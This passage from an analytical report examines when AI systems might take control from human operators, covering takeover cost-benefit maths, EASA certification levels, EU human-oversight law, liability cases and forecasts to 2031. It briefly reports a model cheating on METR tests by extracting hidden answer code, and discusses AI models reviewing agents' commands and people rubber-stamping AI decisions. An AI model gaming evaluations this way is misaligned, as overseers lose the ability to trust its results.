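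Engineers can also make the machine slower to intervene. If a cautious version makes a tenth as many false takeovers but detects only 60 percent of emergencies, it does better than the original when a false takeover does more than about 390 units of harm. Autoland's 20-minute timer is an example of this caution.

A cancel button affects both sides of the inequality. If operators cancel a share q of false takeovers before any harm is done, and a share k of the real rescues, the condition becomes

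r × d × (1 − k) × L > f × (1 − q) × C.

An unconscious pilot can't cancel a rescue, so k is zero. If alert pilots cancel 80 percent of false takeovers in time, the limit rises from 950 to 4,750. A suicidal pilot would cancel every rescue, so k is 1 and the function is useless. This helps explain why regulators have approved cancellable systems for pilots who faint but nothing comparable for pilots who intend to crash.

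The numbers are hard to obtain in advance. To be 95 percent confident that false takeovers happen no more than once in 100,000 hours, testers need about 300,000 hours without one. Measuring d is even harder because a real emergency occurs only once in a million hours. Testers therefore have to stage emergencies, and an actor slumped over the controls may be easier to detect than a pilot who is slowly losing consciousness. Hackers who learn to trigger takeovers at will can also make the measured rate of false takeovers irrelevant.

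This obstacle shrank in 2025 and 2026 for AI agents, which usually need only one more attempt after a mistaken block, but it hardly shrank for vehicles. In American tests of 2025 cars, automatic braking still performed poorly at high speed and in low light, and in Autoland's first real activation, both pilots were fit to fly.

### Why learned systems are hard to certify

The target for an airliner system is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets it would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is impractical. Regulators therefore judge ordinary software by how engineers built it. Engineers write down what the software must do, link each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test that the code meets it.

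Training a system on data breaks that link. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) explained that engineers may be unable to fully describe a learned system's behaviour by breaking down its requirements, and that the behaviour can't be separated from the data and the learning process. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) adds that a change in the input too small for a person to notice can alter the output.

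The agency's proposed solution is "learning assurance". Aviation Today (2021) reported that this means checking that the training data are correct, complete and representative, and that the system performs adequately on data it has never seen. EASA called the second check the main challenge. It would be especially difficult for a system that judges whether a pilot is fit to fly, because there are very few recordings of pilots fainting at the controls and fewer still of pilots preparing to crash. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA also doesn't specify tools or processes, so how developers can meet its objectives "remains an open question".

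EASA sorts AI by how much it leaves to people. The table omits Level 0, which covers background data processing with no link to a decision, because it matters little here. For the other levels, it shows the state of the rules in September 2026 and the dates that industry gave EASA in 2023 for large commercial aircraft and air traffic control.

| Level | Who acts | Rules | First approvals expected |
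|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI informs or advises, and a person decides | General rules proposed | 2025 |
| 2 | AI also acts, under a person's oversight | General rules proposed | About 2035 |
| 3A | AI acts, and a person can override it | Exploratory paper only | About 2035 |
| 3B | AI acts, and nobody can override it | Exploratory paper only | Between 2035 and 2050 |

A learned system that took control from a pilot would probably belong to Level 3A if the pilot could cancel the takeover and to Level 3B if not. EASA's example of a 3B action is keeping a flight safe after human oversight has been lost. The agency had in mind a drone that loses its radio link, but an aircraft whose pilot has fainted is in much the same position. Guillaume Soudain, who leads the agency's AI work, said in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* that Level 3B would need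 "extremely powerful safety and security analyses" as well as an ethical assessment.

Aviation rules for AI are advancing slowly. EASA published its first proposal, on AI that assists people or works in a team with them, in November 2025 (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, 2025). Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them (AVweb, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of regulations to amend.

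EASA first explored Level 3 in a draft paper in June 2026, describing it as opening the way to operations in which the person is "either remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026). The paper isn't binding, and under the 2023 timetable EASA will finish its Level 3 guidance in 2028. Products are not far ahead of the rules. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that the agency had a framework for certifying an assistant in 2025. One of the cockpit systems shown at EASA's conference in September 2026 was still an adviser, and its maker stressed that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

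One idea in the June paper could help takeover systems in particular. According to a blogger's summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA would let developers meet a standard one step lower if their AI demonstrably made flying safer overall. Regulators have traditionally considered what happens when a system fails (f × C in the terms used above) but given no credit for the accidents it prevents (r × d × L). But the concession would never apply where a failure could be catastrophic, which would almost certainly exclude a machine able to lock a pilot out of an airliner's controls.

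Aviation professionals are also wary. In an EASA survey reported by Airport Industry-News, they gave eight imagined uses of AI an average acceptance score of 4.4 out of 7. About two-thirds had reservations, and they rejected one of the uses outright.

Certification rules have therefore loosened, but not yet enough for a learned system to take over an airliner. The use of machine learning is a bigger obstacle than the authority to take control. EASA approved Autoland, which follows written rules, for another aircraft model in the same month that it was still working through comments on AI assistants.

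### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so the Act doesn't require a person to approve every action.

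A machine that overrules its operator might still comply with Article 14 if someone else oversees it, because the article doesn't require the overseer to be the person at the controls. If an aircraft locked out its pilot but a team on the ground could release the controls, there would still be human oversight. Lawless's proposal for the Germanwings flight included people on the ground, though they would need a reliable radio link and protection against hackers.

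The EU AI Act's human oversight duty applies to vehicles only indirectly. The Act tells EU authorities to take its requirements into account when they write rules for aircraft, cars and trains, which is why EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is drafting its own rules. Military systems are exempt. Programming agents are usually not covered either, because the duty applies only to high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. AI agents have gained authority fastest where the duty doesn't apply, though its absence is only part of the reason.

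In 2023 EASA expected that truly autonomous aircraft might need a change to Article 14. The June 2026 paper apparently looks for ways to satisfy the article instead. The blog describes "remote oversight", in which a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, and "delegated oversight", in which a separate machine does the monitoring in place of a person. Delegated oversight resembles the use of a second model to review a programming agent's commands. It is doubtful that this satisfies Article 14, which refers to oversight by "natural persons", unless people can still override the second machine.

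The EU has postponed the duty without weakening it much. It was due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 and to AI built into regulated products from August 2027. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In the United States, the nearest equivalent for weapons is the "human judgment" clause of Directive 3000.09, which President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to revise.

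Adding a person to an automated system doesn't always protect what lawmakers want to protect. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, examined five cases, from railway safety to automated phone calls, in which legislators, courts or regulators responded to automation by putting a person into the loop or taking one out. She found that this tended to backfire, because people and machines depend on each other in ways the rules didn't account for. Five chosen cases can't show how often such rules fail, but they are a good reason to ask what the person in the loop will be able to do.

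### Who pays when the machine had control?

According to Chesterman, legal responsibility for a car becomes uncertain between Level 2 and Level 3 of a widely used industry scale of automation. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the car monitors the road, and the driver may look away but must respond when asked to take over. Uber's test car was in theory at Level 2, but its operator behaved as if it were at Level 3.

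A takeover doesn't fit neatly into either level. The driver is legally in charge until the car takes control, perhaps for three seconds, and again afterwards. If the car hits a cyclist during those three seconds, the driver will blame the car, and the manufacturer will argue that the driver created the emergency.

Past disputes suggest that the person will get much of the blame. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of autopilots and cruise control, Elish and Hwang found that the law and the public kept focusing on human responsibility even as machines did more of the work. The same happened after Herzberg's death. Uber settled with her family, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

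If operators take the blame whatever the machine does, manufacturers have little reason to give it the power to take over. A company that does so may be sued over every false takeover, while most of the benefit of a rescue goes to the people saved and their insurers. Suppose the manufacturer in the earlier example earns, through higher sales, a tenth of the losses its machine averts, and pays the full cost of its mistakes. It then profits from adding the function only if a false takeover costs less than 95 units, though society would gain as long as the cost stayed below 950. Many useful systems would never reach the market unless a law required them, as one did with Positive Train Control.

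The incentive changes if courts also hold manufacturers responsible for not intervening. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The driver had switched on Autopilot, dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, and he had admitted fault. This was only one jury's decision, but it gives manufacturers a reason to worry about liability when their cars don't take control.

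European law has moved in the same direction. A new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it lets courts presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. But the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an approved car drives itself, and makes a company answerable instead. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in 2027.

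Liability tightened for manufacturers in 2025 and 2026. In the short run, that probably discourages companies from letting AI systems take control, because they can't predict how courts will rule when a system does. Clear rules could eventually have the opposite effect, since companies can insure against a cost they can estimate. Aviation hasn't settled the matter either. In September 2026, EASA suggested questions for authorities to ask developers, including who remains responsible when advanced automation makes the decision.

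### People are poor at watching machines

Rules that keep a person in charge assume the person is paying attention. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to spend two hours watching a pointer move round a dial and reporting its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25 percent in each half-hour after that.

A helpful machine can make people less attentive. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, and some had a computer that alerted them to events they had to respond to. The computer was usually right, but it sometimes failed to report an event that was visible on the instruments. Students without the computer responded to 97 percent of these events, and students with it responded to 59 percent. When the computer recommended something the instruments contradicted, students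 followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time. The students were not trained pilots, but professionals have made similar mistakes in simulators.

Even a person who is ready to take over needs time to do so. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. UN rules let a self-driving car begin to stop after ten seconds without a response, so the car could start braking before a slow but conscious driver takes over.

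These experiments are short and artificial. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies of people working with AI and found that many used games. The review didn't grade the studies' quality, and it called for longer research in real workplaces. We can't tell from laboratory figures how well an airline captain pays attention after ten years with a reliable autopilot.

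Air France flight 447 is the best-known example of an aircraft returning control to people who weren't ready for it. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot while the captain was on a rest break. When ice blocked the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall. According to Breaking Defense, the junior pilot kept pulling back on the stick, and investigators never established why.

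The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. When the measured speed became very low, the computers treated the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

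The speed readings had been wrong for less than a minute. A machine that held the aircraft's attitude and engine power steady until the readings recovered would probably have done better than the crew. But the computers had lost data they needed and had no reliable way to tell which readings were true. Acting on false readings can also kill people, as the MCAS crashes had shown by 2019. Igor Cherepinsky, who designed automated helicopters at Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that engineers hand control back to people when they don't know how to solve a problem, even if the person "may have zero chance of success".

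Cherepinsky wanted the computer to monitor the pilot throughout the flight and to return control in a crisis only when it had confirmed he was ready. That would prevent some bad handovers. It would also require the computer to assess the pilot's fitness and keep control from him if it found him unfit, which is very close to what Sofge, Lawless and Mittu predicted.

Safeguards that depend on people can fail even when everyone is alert. After a Patriot battery shot down a British jet in 2003, the US Army kept its launchers on standby so that they couldn't fire automatically, but the computer that controlled them stayed in automatic mode. When a false missile warning appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only for the crew to prepare. Making the launchers ready reconnected them to the computer, which fired and killed an American pilot.

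Poor supervision strengthens both the case for letting a machine take over and the case against it. An inattentive operator lets more situations become emergencies, which raises r and makes a rescue system more valuable. The same operator is less likely to cancel a false takeover in time, which lowers q and makes the system more dangerous. Which case is stronger depends mostly on what happens if the machine is wrong and nobody corrects it.

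In 2025 and 2026, two industries drew opposite conclusions from the limits of human judgment. After its testers approved most of the dangerous commands they reviewed, Anthropic made a second AI model the default reviewer. Even after AI agents committed breaches that summer, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI went back to relying on people to approve every action.

EASA had been considering whether airlines could leave one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rested. Its 2023 roadmap listed this among the uses that would bring more capable AI into the cockpit. In June 2025 it published research which concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots on duty. One concern was that a lone pilot might fall asleep or become incapacitated. Keeping a second pilot in the cockpit removes much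 of that danger, and with it one of the strongest reasons for airlines to buy a machine that can take over.

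## What do forecasters expect by 2031?

Forecasters have published many dates for when AI will gain particular abilities, but few for when people will let it use them on its own authority. Recent forecasts expect AI to automate programming and AI research between 2028 and 2030. The evidence on what AI will be allowed to do includes a footnote in a well-known scenario, a set of British government scenarios without probabilities, a European timetable and a tiny betting market. None of these gives a usable probability that AI will be taking control from human operators by the end of 2031.

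### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, also produces the most cited measure of AI progress. It gives models tasks, mainly in software, and compares the results with how long people need for the same work. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites a rise in the best models' horizon from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon therefore doubled about every three months over that period.

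By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. It published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and some that it estimated would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week. The horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

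At that rate, the time horizon would double about 17 times by the end of 2031 and reach roughly 2,500 years of one person's work. Nobody can time a person on a task that long, so METR would have to stop measuring horizons this way long before then, even if the trend continued.

The trend is clearest for tasks whose results a computer can check. Models did worse on METR's tests of judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success, is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Deciding whether a pilot is fit to fly is that kind of problem, so rapid progress in programming may not carry over to it.

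Cheating makes the horizons less certain. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. People also have reason to limit the authority of a model that breaks the rules to finish a task.

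Even an accurate 50% horizon is a poor guide to reliability in critical work. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's failures arrive at a constant rate. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

P = 2^(−t/H),

where H is its 50% horizon. The longest task it can complete with probability P is H × log₂(1/P). With a horizon of 40 hours, the model could do tasks of about 13 hours with 80 percent success, but 99.9 percent success would limit it to three and a half minutes. Real failures are less regular than this. Still, someone could sensibly give such a model a week of programming, and check the result afterwards, without trusting it to lock out a pilot.

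### Dates for automated coders, researchers and AGI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when an "automated coder" will exist, basing its dates partly on METR's chart. It defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo (2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

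These dates are sensitive to their assumptions. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which reduces the time needed for ten doublings from 55 months to 40. He had also lowered the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder must complete with 80 percent success from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, that change brings the date forward by about six months. The group planned to update its forecasts every quarter, so these medians may be out of date.

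OpenAI's target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It said it was "making strong progress" towards this, according to The Indian Express' November article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A company's target is weaker evidence than an independent forecast, because ambitious targets help attract investors and staff.

The same article describes an 11-week investigation by METR into how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers still controlled the process and used AI largely as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

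Outsiders can't fully check these findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Forecasters disagree about how these developments compare with *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. In April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that events were moving about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) interpreted METR's report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* to mean that events were several months ahead of the scenario. He noted that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

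That same month, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI was falling further behind the forecasts. He used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Between June and October, the length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80 percent success grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

Naam and Mowshowitz could both be partly right. AI can speed up a company's research by doing thousands of short tasks well, even if it can't complete a long project alone. Naam's data may also reflect what staff choose to delegate, since the data can't show whether AI could do a month-long job if staff never give it one.

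Older forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level capabilities, differ far more. *AGI Has Been Delayed*, published by the roboticist Rodney Brooks in May 2019, collected several. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029. The estimate from a Future of Life Institute survey was about 2050, and the average answer from 18 people in a book by Martin Ford was 2099.

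Brooks, one of the 18, had answered 2200. Without him, the average would have been about 2093. All these forecasts were made before today's language models existed, so they are better evidence of how widely experts can disagree about AGI than of what experts expect now.

### What forecasters expect people to allow

A footnote in *AI 2027* contains one of the few explicit forecasts of how much authority AI systems will have. In the scenario, AI assistants in mid-2025 still ask users to confirm purchases. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected that most people would at first be reluctant to let an assistant buy things without oversight, but that automatic approval of small purchases would become normal "over the next few years" as assistants became more reliable and earned trust.

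This forecast is plausible but hard to score. Amazon's Rufus has been able to buy an item at a preset price since November 2025, but judging whether such purchases are normal would require knowing how many customers use the option. The footnote also does not define "small" or specify the number of years. It omits a reason that programming agents gained authority, too. Anthropic made automatic review the default partly because people reviewed commands so poorly themselves.

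In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 to help officials test their policies. It stresses that they are not predictions and gives no likelihoods. The scenarios leave out any intervention by the British government, which could affect how much authority AI receives. The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on AI's ability and on adoption, which includes how much autonomy people give AI. Even a score of 1 for ability means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

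| Scenario | Ability | Adoption | Delegation by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | Organisations often limit AI's access and autonomy |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | Organisations often grant significant access and autonomy |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | People stay "in the loop" for most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | People are "out of the loop" for most cognitive tasks but approve major strategy |
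| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | People nominally approve major decisions but usually rubber-stamp them |

AI has the same ability score in two scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and in both it can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, social and legal considerations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved. In Transformation Economy, firms built around AI disrupt slower competitors, which encourages other businesses to accept the legal risks of using it. If both scenarios are plausible, even a perfect forecast of AI's ability wouldn't be enough to predict how much authority it will have.

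In the scenarios, "in the loop" has a looser meaning than the definition that requires a person to approve each action. In Augmented Growth, it covers people who review finished work or set strategy while teams of agents carry out the steps. Under the stricter definitions, some of those people would be "on the loop" and others would only be auditing the results.

For aviation, the closest thing to an official forecast is EASA's 2023 timetable, which puts the first approvals of AI that acts by itself in large commercial aircraft at about 2035. If it holds, no learned system will be taking control from airline pilots by 2031. It is a poor guide to small aircraft or drones. The timetable also affects the outcome, because manufacturers are unlikely to spend much on a product that nobody can approve for another nine years.

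Prediction markets can give probabilities for such questions, but their reliability depends on the trading behind them. One example is *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* on Manifold, where people bet with play money. A "yes" required credible reports that a generative AI system had chosen a human target and carried out a lethal strike without a person giving the final command, even if someone was watching and could have intervened. The market excluded drones that recognise targets with ordinary computer vision, which rules out much of the guidance software in Ukraine.

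The market's probability was 11 percent on 24 March 2026. It apparently had five traders, who had traded only 87 units of play money. Manifold was offering newcomers 1,000 units, so one new user could have moved the price a lot, and the 11 percent deserves almost no weight. The question is also about whether a strike will happen by the end of 2026, not whether any government will adopt a policy of allowing one.

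### Were the driverless-car forecasts wrong about permission?

Many dated forecasts about handing control to cars are now old enough to check. In his May 2019 post, Brooks also listed several by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, from an article in The Ringer. In 2015 Musk predicted that Teslas would have "complete autonomy" by 2017 and regulatory approval a year later. In 2016 he predicted that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017. In 2017 he predicted that people could sleep safely in their Teslas in about two years. In 2019 he said that the following year a million cars would have self-driving hardware reliable enough that nobody would need to pay attention.

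Brooks replied by predicting that on 31 December 2020 no Tesla taxis would be carrying paying members of the public on ordinary streets without a human safety driver. He was right, since Tesla carried no such passengers until 2025.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviews 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. He reports that 18 had come due and none had come true, even late. His standard is strict, because he doesn't count a car as fully self-driving if remote staff sometimes help it.

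Brooks has a good record, partly because he often predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, which is wrong only if it happens sooner. In 2018 he predicted that a major US city would have a driverless taxi service with freely chosen pick-up and drop-off points no earlier than 2032. He now accepts that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco eight years early. He still disputes that it counts, because of the remote staff and because the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. That is debatable, since passengers do ride with nobody in the driver's seat.

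Brooks had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared himself right 18 months early, even allowing for remote help. He expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and thought it could not grow fivefold in 2027. He had again underestimated its expansion, as Waymo had reached about 15 cities by the autumn. It would still need to grow a little more than threefold to reach 50, which is unlikely in a year.

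One of Brooks's forecasts was explicitly about authority. In 2018 he predicted that by 2031 a major city would ban human-driven cars from a substantial area, leaving its streets to driverless cars. He now considers that forecast "in grave danger", because no city except perhaps Singapore has considered the idea.

In his 2015 forecast, Musk allowed one year for regulators to approve a finished system, but Tesla didn't have one. Arizona's governor permitted fully driverless cars, under conditions set in a March 2018 executive order, before Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public there in October 2020. The failed forecasts are therefore good evidence that executives overestimate how soon their products will work, but weak evidence that regulators will hold back working products.

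These forecasts also come from people with cars and shares to sell. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, was more accurate in 2019. He predicted that small-scale driverless services would appear within five years, which they did, but that driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years to spread across the roads. Brooks cites the longer forecast, and a reader's comment below his post quotes the shorter one from The Verge. Whether driverless cars were close in 2019 depended on whether "close" referred to the first service or to ordinary use everywhere.

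### Will authority follow ability quickly?

The main reason to expect AI systems to gain authority soon after they become more capable is that human approval takes up a larger share of the total time as the systems get faster. Suppose an agent works on a job for 60 minutes, then waits six more for a person to approve its actions. Approval takes up about 9 percent of the total time. If a better agent does the same work in six minutes, approval takes up half. A company that removes the approval step can then finish twice as many jobs in the same time, and its competitors have to do the same or find some other advantage.

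In most of its scenarios, the Government Office for Science expects commercial and national security pressures to lead to rapid, extensive adoption of AI. Companies face this pressure from competitors, and militaries face it from enemies. One commercial product, Anthropic's auto mode, went from research preview to default in less than five months.

People who expect a lag can reply that competition creates less pressure to adopt these systems where everyone has to follow the same safety rule. If no airline may use a learned system to overrule a pilot, none loses customers by waiting. Such rules are most likely where mistakes harm other people. A programmer who turns off permission checks risks mainly his own files or his employer's, whereas an airline that lets a machine lock out pilots risks its passengers' lives.

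However, countries also compete, and that can weaken the rules. In his order to rewrite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, President Trump blamed bureaucracy for slowing AI adoption. But accidents can lead to stricter rules and more cautious company plans. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after the breaches of 2026, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May after several safety incidents, according to Brooks.

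Another reason to expect a lag is that evidence of safety depends on hours of use, so developers may not be able to collect it any faster as models improve. The takeover system in the earlier example needs about 300,000 hours of testing without a false takeover. Ten aircraft flying ten hours a day would need more than eight years to log those hours. A thousand aircraft would need a month, but a regulator may be unwilling to let that many use the system before seeing the evidence. If the developer replaces the model every six months, some of the testing has to start again, so rapid progress could delay approval.

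A developer can avoid part of this problem by having the software on a large fleet record when it would have taken control, while the pilots keep flying. Engineers can then count the unnecessary takeovers without risking passengers. They would learn much less about real rescues, because emergencies are rare, and nothing about how pilots would respond when the software overrode their controls.

The two sides may also be measuring different things. In the Take-Off scenario, people keep the formal right to approve major decisions but almost always accept recommendations they struggle to understand. A lawyer could truthfully report in 2031 that humans at a company still had final authority, even if an engineer there found that nobody had refused a recommendation for a year. Forecasters would need to specify whether they mean formal authority or how often people use it, since laws and job descriptions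 would show only the formal authority.
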